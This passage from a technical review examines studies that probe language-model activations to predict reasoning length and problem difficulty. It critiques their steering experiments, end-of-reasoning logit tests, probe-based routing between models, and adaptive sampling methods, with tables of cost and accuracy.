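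Across five natural-language datasets and three models, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from the constant guess. On GSM8K, the probe worked about as well for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as for Llama. These results cover only answers that finished within 1,024 tokens, which excludes about 15% of Llama's answers on MATH. Reasoning models often write several thousand tokens, and chance may have a larger or smaller effect on answers that long.

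Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether the estimate improves as the model writes. They compared a probe that reads every token of the answer with a countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. Reading the later tokens reduced Llama's average error from 44.0 to 36.6 tokens on GSM8K and from 123.3 to 109.9 on MATH. It made no difference on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions. The later tokens helped noticeably in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Some of this gain may come from extra training data, since the per-token probe trains on every position in an answer and the prompt probe trains on only one position.

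The estimate can also rise partway through. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving GSM8K problems, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by about 1 at matched positions. The model's activations might reflect extra work ahead, but a probe that had only learned to associate "Wait" with long answers would show the same rise.

*LARFT* (2026) also finds length information early, at the first generated token. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) suggests that models that handle both images and text adjust their reasoning length to a problem's difficulty.

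### A steering direction built from difficulty levels

To steer reasoning length, Sheng and colleagues didn't use the weights of their length probe. They used the five difficulty levels in MATH. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for each level and subtracted the average for level 1:

$$r_i = \mu_{\text{level } i} - \mu_{\text{level } 1}, \qquad i = 2, 3, 4, 5$$

The four vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosines of about 0.99 in the layer where they agree best. They also get longer as difficulty rises, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models write at each level.

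Some similarity was inevitable because all four vectors subtract the same average. If the five averages differed only by random offsets of equal size, the cosines would still be about 0.5. The measured cosines of 0.99 are far higher, so the levels probably lie close to a line. It is less clear that this line represents length, since difficulty and token count both rise from level to level, and four vectors can't separate them.

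For steering, they averaged the four vectors and added the result at every layer and token, scaled by strengths from −0.2 to +0.2. The residual stream carries each layer's addition forward, so the additions accumulate and the total change in later layers is larger than these strengths suggest.

Steering towards "easy" shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, while the text after the reasoning stayed about the same length. Steering towards "hard" usually lengthened the reasoning. The vector also had an effect outside mathematics. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

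| Model | Tokens at −0.2 | Tokens at 0 | Tokens at +0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17.4% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |

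GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three of the models score well below that at a steering strength of −0.2, which suggests that they often fail to give a usable answer. At that strength, the vector seems to do more than shorten the reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model is an exception to the general pattern, because steering in either direction shortens its reasoning.

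The accuracy gains from steering towards "hard" are mostly small. They range from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on MATH500, and from 1.3 to 5.8 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. With eight attempts per problem, a gain of 5.8 points is 14 more correct answers out of 240. If the variance per attempt on a typical AIME problem is about 0.1, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The largest gain would then be only about two standard errors, and it would be even weaker evidence if Sheng and colleagues picked the best of several steering strengths.

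A LiveCodeBench task gives stronger evidence. When the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model had to work out what a program does when run, its accuracy rose steadily from 79.5% without steering to 93.6% at +0.15, while its reasoning grew from about 1,200 to 2,900 tokens. However, the 14-billion-parameter version got 91.0% on the same task without steering. The larger model may have been stopping too early, which extra reasoning could fix. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, shorter reasoning raised accuracy from 8.7% to 26.3%. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to problems with long answers, which can stop following the instructions or get cut off.

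These experiments are evidence that steering changes the length of the reasoning, because the change is usually gradual and the text after the reasoning stays the same length. But the main steering experiments don't test a random direction for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to this vector. The result also differs from that of steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where pushing towards "easy" raised accuracy, perhaps by repairing broken outputs.

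Merzouk and colleagues steered along a direction fitted to token counts. They took the part of their per-token probe that reads layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to that layer's activations on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The average answer was 227 tokens without steering, 155 at a strength of −8, and 283 at +8. They chose the layer and range after trying three layers. At layer 16, a strength of +4 made most answers run to the token limit, and at layer 8 the same strength made answers shorter. They didn't measure accuracy or try random directions, so the experiment shows that the direction can change answer length, but not that the model normally uses it.

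### The token that ends the reasoning

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it produces a marker that closes the reasoning section. Before producing each token, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Sheng and colleagues found that steering towards "easy" raises the closing marker's logit and steering towards "hard" lowers it. Steering changes this logit much more than it changes the logits of randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole text.

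Small changes in this logit could have large effects on length. Adding $c$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^c$. Suppose the model had a 1 in 4,000 chance of closing its reasoning at each token, so that it wrote 4,000 tokens on average. Raising the logit by 0.7 would double the odds and roughly halve the length. (In practice, the chance is concentrated at points where the model has just reached an answer.)

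This suggests that the vector might directly change the chance of stopping at each token, even if the model hasn't planned a target length. Sheng and colleagues tried to rule this out by multiplying the marker's logit by 2 or 0.8 without steering. Doubling it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH500 from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the text after the reasoning grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Doubling had little effect on the other models. Multiplying by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero in all five models. They conclude that the change in the logit results from planning rather than causing it.

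The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it multiplies the marker's logit, whereas steering adds a small amount to it at each position. If the logit is 20, multiplying it by 0.8 lowers it by 4 and divides the odds by about 55, while doubling it multiplies the odds by almost 500 million. If the logit is negative, doubling it makes the marker less likely. A fairer test would add the same amount that steering adds at each position. Another would steer the model while holding the marker's logit at its unsteered value. If the reasoning still changed length, the vector would have to affect length through something other than that logit.

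Sheng and colleagues also point out that steering changes the logits of words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which often introduce second thoughts. But the changes they list for "Wait" are below one ten-millionth, too small to affect how often the model writes it.

### Do models write more on problems they can already solve?

Reasoning length could follow how hard humans find a problem, the model's own chance of failure, or both. Lugoloobi and colleagues examined both relationships for GPT-OSS-20B on AMC. At every reasoning level, longer outputs were associated with higher human-labelled difficulty, a lower success rate, and lower success as predicted by the probes. These trends were stronger at higher reasoning levels.

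They interpret this as a sign that reasoning length reflects human difficulty "rather than model uncertainty", and that the model uses tokens on problems well within its ability. But if outputs are longer where success is lower, length also correlates with the model's failures. We would then expect some correlation between length and human difficulty anyway, because the problems people find hard are often the ones the model fails. For example, if length has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's failures, and failures have a correlation of 0.5 with human difficulty, then length and human difficulty would have a correlation of about $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ even with no separate connection between them.

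It is also hard to tell which problems the model "can already solve". Its majority-vote accuracy on AMC rises from 60% at low reasoning to 84% at high, so the longer reasoning may be necessary for roughly a quarter of the problems. The relationship could also run the other way, since a model that hasn't found an answer tends to keep writing.

Lugoloobi and colleagues could test this with the answers they already have. They could take the AMC problems that GPT-OSS solves in all five attempts at low reasoning, and check whether, at high reasoning, it writes more on the ones people find harder. If it does, it is probably using more tokens than it needs on those problems. Sheng and colleagues found some evidence of this in other models when they used steering to shorten the reasoning substantially on the easiest MATH500 problems without reducing accuracy.

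### Length and expert ratings

Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, measured how the length of a solution relates to difficulty levels assigned by experts. They gave six models, none of them a reasoning model, 1,000 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and Omni-MATH. This is the share of the variation in difficulty level that different measurements explain:

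| Measurement | HARP | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model was correct | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Length of the solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Both | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| Length of the problem | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Solution length predicts expert difficulty slightly better than correctness does, though neither predicts it well. The table also shows that these models tend to write longer solutions to problems that experts rate as harder, even after accounting for whether the solutions are correct. The GPT-OSS analysis lacks this comparison. On HARP, adding length to correctness raises the explained share of variance from 13.5% to 25.2%, which implies a partial correlation of about $\sqrt{0.117/0.865} \approx 0.37$. On Omni-MATH, the partial correlation is about 0.22.

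That doesn't prove that models write more on problems they could solve easily. A single attempt is a noisy measure of ability, so some of what length adds could still reflect the model's chance of success. Harder problems may also need more steps to write down.

The pattern disappears on 360 problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students, where solution length has a correlation below 0.10 with difficulty level. All these problems are rated 7 to 9 on the experts' scale, and a narrow range usually lowers correlations. But contestants' scores correlate with the same levels at 0.80 in absolute value, so the narrow range doesn't fully explain the result. The models' accuracy also stays about the same from level 7 to level 9. Solution length therefore seems to separate easy contests from hard ones better than it ranks very hard problems.

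### Are the difficulty and length directions the same?

Sheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they applied their length probe to the vector they had built from difficulty levels. The vector usually produced a positive number of predicted tokens, and they take this as further evidence that it controls reasoning length. But the result follows almost automatically from how they built the vector. If $w$ is the length probe's weight vector, then

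$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{hard}}-\mu_{\text{easy}}) = w\cdot\mu_{\text{hard}} - w\cdot\mu_{\text{easy}}$$

The right-hand side is the average predicted length for hard problems minus the average for easy ones. It has to be positive if the probe works and models write more on hard problems. (Sheng and colleagues also add the probe's constant, which doesn't belong in a prediction about a difference.)

The two directions can be nearly perpendicular even when the result is positive. For example, if the length probe has weights $(1, 0)$ and the difficulty vector is $(1, 10)$, the prediction is positive, but the angle between the two vectors is about 84 degrees (cosine 0.10).

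The angle would be more informative, but it can also mislead. Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still make nearly identical predictions if the activation entries they use rise and fall together. Conversely, when the vectors are differences between average activations, the easy-to-hard and short-to-long vectors will be similar even if the model represents difficulty and length separately, because hard problems also tend to get long reasoning.

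A researcher could avoid this by holding one property fixed while varying the other. One vector would run from short to long reasoning among level 3 problems, and the other from level 1 to level 5 among problems with about 2,000 reasoning tokens. If the cosine between these vectors were near 1, the model would probably represent difficulty and length together. If it were no higher than the cosine between vectors built from shuffled labels, the model would represent difficulty and length largely separately.

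Steering could then show which property affects the output. If $u$ is a length direction scaled to length 1, the part of a difficulty vector $r$ that doesn't overlap with it is

$$r_\perp = r - (r\cdot u)\,u$$

If adding $r_\perp$ still lengthened the reasoning, difficulty would affect length through more than the overlap. Gjølbye and colleagues intervened along a probe's difficulty direction to test whether it controls the shape of the path that the hidden states take during reasoning. The shape didn't change in step with the strength of the intervention. Because this result is about the path rather than the number of tokens, it doesn't settle how difficulty affects length.

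Length probes may also detect more than difficulty. Merzouk and colleagues tested their per-token probes on prompts to count up or down to a given number, where length varies but difficulty hardly does. On these prompts, probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess in 10 of 18 cases, although often by modest amounts. Probes trained on counting never worked on ordinary questions. Sheng and colleagues found that their probe predicted longer reasoning when they altered everyday questions with an attack designed to make models overthink. The underlying questions were no harder, though the altered prompts may have looked harder.

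None of these studies reports the angle between a difficulty direction and a length direction, or measures difficulty with a separate probe while steering along a length direction. Sheng and colleagues already have the hidden states, difficulty levels and token counts for five models, so they could calculate the angle without generating new answers.

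## Is the signal good enough to decide how much computation a problem gets?

Success probes can lower the cost of solving problems at equal accuracy, but the size of the saving depends on what they are compared with. On MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose a model for each problem, and matched their strongest model's accuracy for 69% less money. Always using a cheaper model that is almost as accurate would have achieved most of that saving without probes. Compared with that model, the probes save roughly 15%.

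### The routing rule

A router sends each problem to one of several models. Lugoloobi and colleagues train a separate probe for each model, which predicts whether the majority vote over five answers will be correct. For a problem $x$, the router chooses the model $i$ with the largest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda c_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the predicted probability of success and $c_i$ is the model's average cost on the training problems, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger $\lambda$ gives up more accuracy to save money.

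Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1, a strong one costs 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. On an easy problem, the probes predict a 0.92 probability of success for the cheap model and 0.96 for the strong one. The cheap model scores higher, with $0.92 - 0.02 = 0.90$ against $0.96 - 0.20 = 0.76$. On a harder problem, the predictions are 0.65 and 0.90, and the strong model scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.63. If $\lambda$ were 0.4, the cheap model would score higher on both problems.

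The rule compares predictions from different probes, so each probe needs calibrated probabilities as well as a correct ranking of problems. If one probe's probabilities were all too high, the rule would send too many problems to its model.

### Five models on three benchmarks

The router could choose between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek's R1-distilled version of it, and GPT-OSS-20B at any of its three reasoning levels. Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated costs from a commercial provider's prices. The costs below seem to be totals for five answers to each of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and the router's costs include running every prompt through all the models.

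| Method on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone, low reasoning | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| R1-distilled Qwen alone | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random model for each problem | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Probe router, $\lambda = 1$ | 89.2% | $5.56 |
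| Probe router, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, $\lambda = 0$ | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of who succeeds | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The probes help match problems to models. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the router sends 40% of the problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and almost none to GPT-OSS at high reasoning. Its accuracy is 92.1%, whereas assigning problems at random in the same proportions would have given about 87%.

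At $\lambda = 0$, the router ignores cost and still sends two thirds of the problems to models other than the strongest one. It solves about 55 more problems than the strongest model would alone. The probes probably detect some of each model's particular strengths, since this gain would be hard to explain if they measured only a general difficulty shared by all the models.

The 69% saving is less impressive because GPT-OSS at high reasoning costs more than three times as much as at medium reasoning on MATH and is only 0.6 percentage points more accurate. It is fairer to compare the router with medium reasoning at the same accuracy, 91.4%. In results that exclude the cost of reading the prompts, the router reaches 90.9% for $8.29 and 91.7% for $10.35, which suggests about $9.60 for 91.4%. Running prompts of 150 tokens through all five models would add about $0.50, bringing the total to about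 $10, which is 15% less than the cost of medium reasoning alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a simpler router that chooses between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS at medium reasoning, and it saved 17% at about the same accuracy.

Choosing a model at random is also an easy baseline to beat, because it sends a fifth of the problems to the most expensive model. A weighted random choice between low and medium reasoning would reach the same 88.7% for about $7.40, less than half the price. The router still does better than this, reaching 89.2% at $\lambda = 1$ for $5.56, compared with about $8.20 for the weighted choice.

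On AIME 2025, the router matches the 93.3% accuracy of high reasoning for $1.13 instead of $1.74. With only 30 problems, luck could explain this. GPT-OSS solves 28 problems at high reasoning and 25 at medium, and the router sent 13 problems to medium, none of them among the three solved only at high reasoning. A random choice of 13 problems would avoid all three about one time in six. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried several values of $\lambda$ on the same test, which made a lucky result more likely. At a different setting, the router got 83.3% for $0.54, slightly worse than using medium reasoning for everything, which gets the same accuracy for $0.49.

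On GSM8K, there is almost nothing to gain from routing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone gets 94.5% of problems right for $0.43, and the router gets 94.5% for $0.47. The router does avoid the expensive models, sending about 96% of problems to either Qwen2.5-Math-7B or GPT-OSS at low reasoning.

### The gap to perfect knowledge

A router with perfect knowledge would send each problem to the cheapest model that solves it. On MATH, it would send Qwen2.5-Math-7B the 83% of problems that this model solves and the 4% that no model solves, or 87% in total. The probe router sends it only 40% at $\lambda = 0.1$. So on at least 43% of all problems, the probe router uses a more expensive model when the cheapest one would have been right. An AUROC of about 0.85 is too low to identify reliably which problems the cheapest model can solve.

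Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the probes limits routing more than the routing rule does. That is plausible, but even the best possible probe would not match routing with perfect knowledge, which includes knowing which attempts will succeed by luck. If five models each had an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. A router with perfect knowledge would pick a successful model whenever there was one, but nothing in the activations before the answer could identify that model.

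### Choosing how many answers to sample

A probe can also determine how many times one model attempts a problem. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* introduces ACTSC, which makes one attempt at easy problems and takes a majority vote over several attempts at hard ones.

ACTSC reads individual neurons in the feed-forward networks at the last prompt token. To find difficulty-sensitive neurons, the researchers compare each neuron's average activation on problems up to a difficulty level $\theta$ with its average on harder ones:

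$$\text{gap}(n,\theta) = E[a_n \mid d \le \theta] - E[a_n \mid d > \theta]$$

They calculate the gap at an easy and a hard threshold and keep the neurons with a positive gap at either threshold. A logistic probe on these neurons then predicts whether a problem is hard. The probe is trained only on MATH problems at level 1 (easy) and level 5 (hard).

The researchers can't have used exactly the selection rule they published. No MATH problem is above level 5, so a hard threshold of 5 leaves no problems above it to compare with the rest. A rule that accepts any positive gap would also keep about half of all neurons by chance, but the researchers describe the selected set as highly sparse.

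ACTSC allows one attempt at a problem if its predicted probability of being hard is below the dataset average. Otherwise the model generates answers in batches of up to five until the most common answer has at least half the votes. The table compares ACTSC with four standard methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 40 attempts per problem. Token counts are in thousands per problem.

| Method | MATH500 attempts | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2025 attempts | AIME 2025 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
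|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 attempts | 40.0 | 21.2 | 66.7% | 40.0 | 37.3 | 16.7% |
| Stop at 95% agreement | 11.3 | 10.3 | 66.8% | 32.6 | 39.3 | 16.7% |
| Stop when five answers match | 16.0 | 11.7 | 66.8% | 37.6 | 37.4 | 16.7% |
| Estimate difficulty by sampling first | 17.5 | 9.6 | 66.7% | 33.9 | 37.9 | 16.7% |
| ACTSC | 6.7 | 5.7 | 69.6% | 26.2 | 27.6 | 13.3% |

Across three models, ACTSC uses 76% to 87% fewer attempts on MATH500 than always making 40, and 25% to 55% fewer on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it uses 8.7 attempts and gets 38.5% right, compared with 36.7% for 40 attempts.

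We can't tell how much of this saving comes from the probe, because ACTSC also stops much sooner on the problems it treats as hard. If three of the first five answers agree, ACTSC stops, while a method that needs 95% agreement continues. An experiment could have separated the two effects by using ACTSC's stopping rule on every problem, or by giving one attempt to a random half of the problems.

The higher accuracy on MATH500 is probably noise. One attempt is usually less reliable than a vote over 40, so using fewer attempts shouldn't help. The other methods' accuracies seem to be averages over repeated runs, since many aren't possible scores for a single run on 500 problems, while ACTSC's figures look like single runs. The drop on AIME 2025 amounts to one problem.

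Using the dataset's average as the cut-off is also a strange choice. It labels roughly half of any dataset "easy", so an AIME problem can get one attempt even if it is harder than nearly every problem in MATH500. A user would also need a representative set of problems in advance to calculate the average.

### Comparisons with cheap alternatives

A model's confidence is one alternative to a probe. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a probe with DEER, which stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough of its answer. The probe is a small neural network that reads the last layer after the prompt and chooses one of three strategies, each with its own prompt, temperature and token limit. The "hard" strategy allows only half the usual tokens because Liu and colleagues expect the model to fail on hard problems anyway.

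Liu and colleagues' method saves 22.4% of tokens on Qwen3-4B and 9.7% on DeepSeek's version of Qwen, compared with always using the normal strategy. DEER uses 27.5% and 53.3% more tokens. But DEER needs no training, and they ran it at its default confidence threshold. A linear probe did worse than their small network, averaging 67.7% accuracy across five token limits against the network's 70.9%. They don't compare the probe or the network with a classifier that reads only the text.

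Milios and Pal (2026) make that comparison in *Scout Before You Route*. They run each prompt through one small model, Qwen3-4B, and train linear probes on its hidden states to predict the success of other models. Those models are GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at five settings in all. As a control, they train the same kind of classifier on vectors from a text-embedding model the same size as Qwen3-4B.

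| Benchmark | Success AUROC, hidden states | Success AUROC, text embeddings | Cost saved against the text-based router |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.83 | 0.75 | 12.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.83 | 0.73 | 18.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.72 | 0.64 | 12.6% |

The reductions in computation are at equal accuracy, so hidden states are more useful than a good summary of the text, at least for these problems. In the earlier trivia experiments, however, text embeddings usually did better.

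The result also shows that a probe can usefully predict one model's success from another model's activations. On LiveCodeBench, the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own activations had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.71. The two studies define success differently, so this comparison doesn't prove that the small model's activations are better predictors.

Milios and Pal also compare their router with the best random mix of models, a more general version of the weighted coin. At equal accuracy, the router costs 23% to 39% less than the mix on the three benchmarks in the table. It saves nothing on three of the nine benchmarks they test. Part of its advantage comes from a second set of probes, which predict how many tokens each model will generate. When the router still predicts success but uses a typical length for each model, as Lugoloobi and colleagues do with average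 cost, it no longer beats the random mix on MMLU-Pro or AIME.

Even with both kinds of probe, the router was less accurate than the most accurate single model on seven of the nine benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is both cheap and accurate, so a router has little room to improve on it. Users also have to choose the balance between cost and accuracy in advance. When Milios and Pal set it using separate problems, accuracy on the test problems missed the target by 2.2 to 5.3 points.

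Text embeddings are particularly weak on unfamiliar kinds of task. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on whole benchmarks left out of the training data, mostly outside competition mathematics and programming. Each router's score was its accuracy minus a penalty for cost. A router that chose models by what had worked on the 100 most similar training prompts scored 0.701 with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.662 with text embeddings, which was no better than always using the best single model. With ridge regression, the gap was much smaller, with hidden states scoring 0.690 and text embeddings 0.680. The paper also found that hidden states more often match prompts with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, which may explain part of the difference.

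### What the probes cost

The main cost is labelling the training data. For MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues need five answers from each of the five models to each of 7,500 training and validation problems, which costs about $116 at the test prices. The router's savings would cover this after about 21,000 problems if the alternative were always using GPT-OSS at high reasoning, but only after over 300,000 if it were medium reasoning.

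Each new problem also needs a forward pass through every model in the pool before the router can choose a model. GPT-OSS needs three passes, one for each reasoning level. These passes take little compute because the models process the problem without generating an answer, but the user has to keep all the models running and have access to their activations.

A shared small model avoids both requirements. In the experiments by Milios and Pal, the 4-billion-parameter model takes 19 to 28 milliseconds per prompt, and larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, don't increase the savings. The models that answer the prompts can be closed, as long as the user can collect their answers and token counts.

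Both methods require new labels when a model or its settings change. The company that hosts the model can matter too. Milios and Pal had to use a single provider throughout because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote answers of significantly different lengths on different providers' servers. They could add a new model with only 10 labelled problems by adjusting the existing predictions for the other models. On four of five benchmarks, this kept most of the saving that fully trained probes gave.
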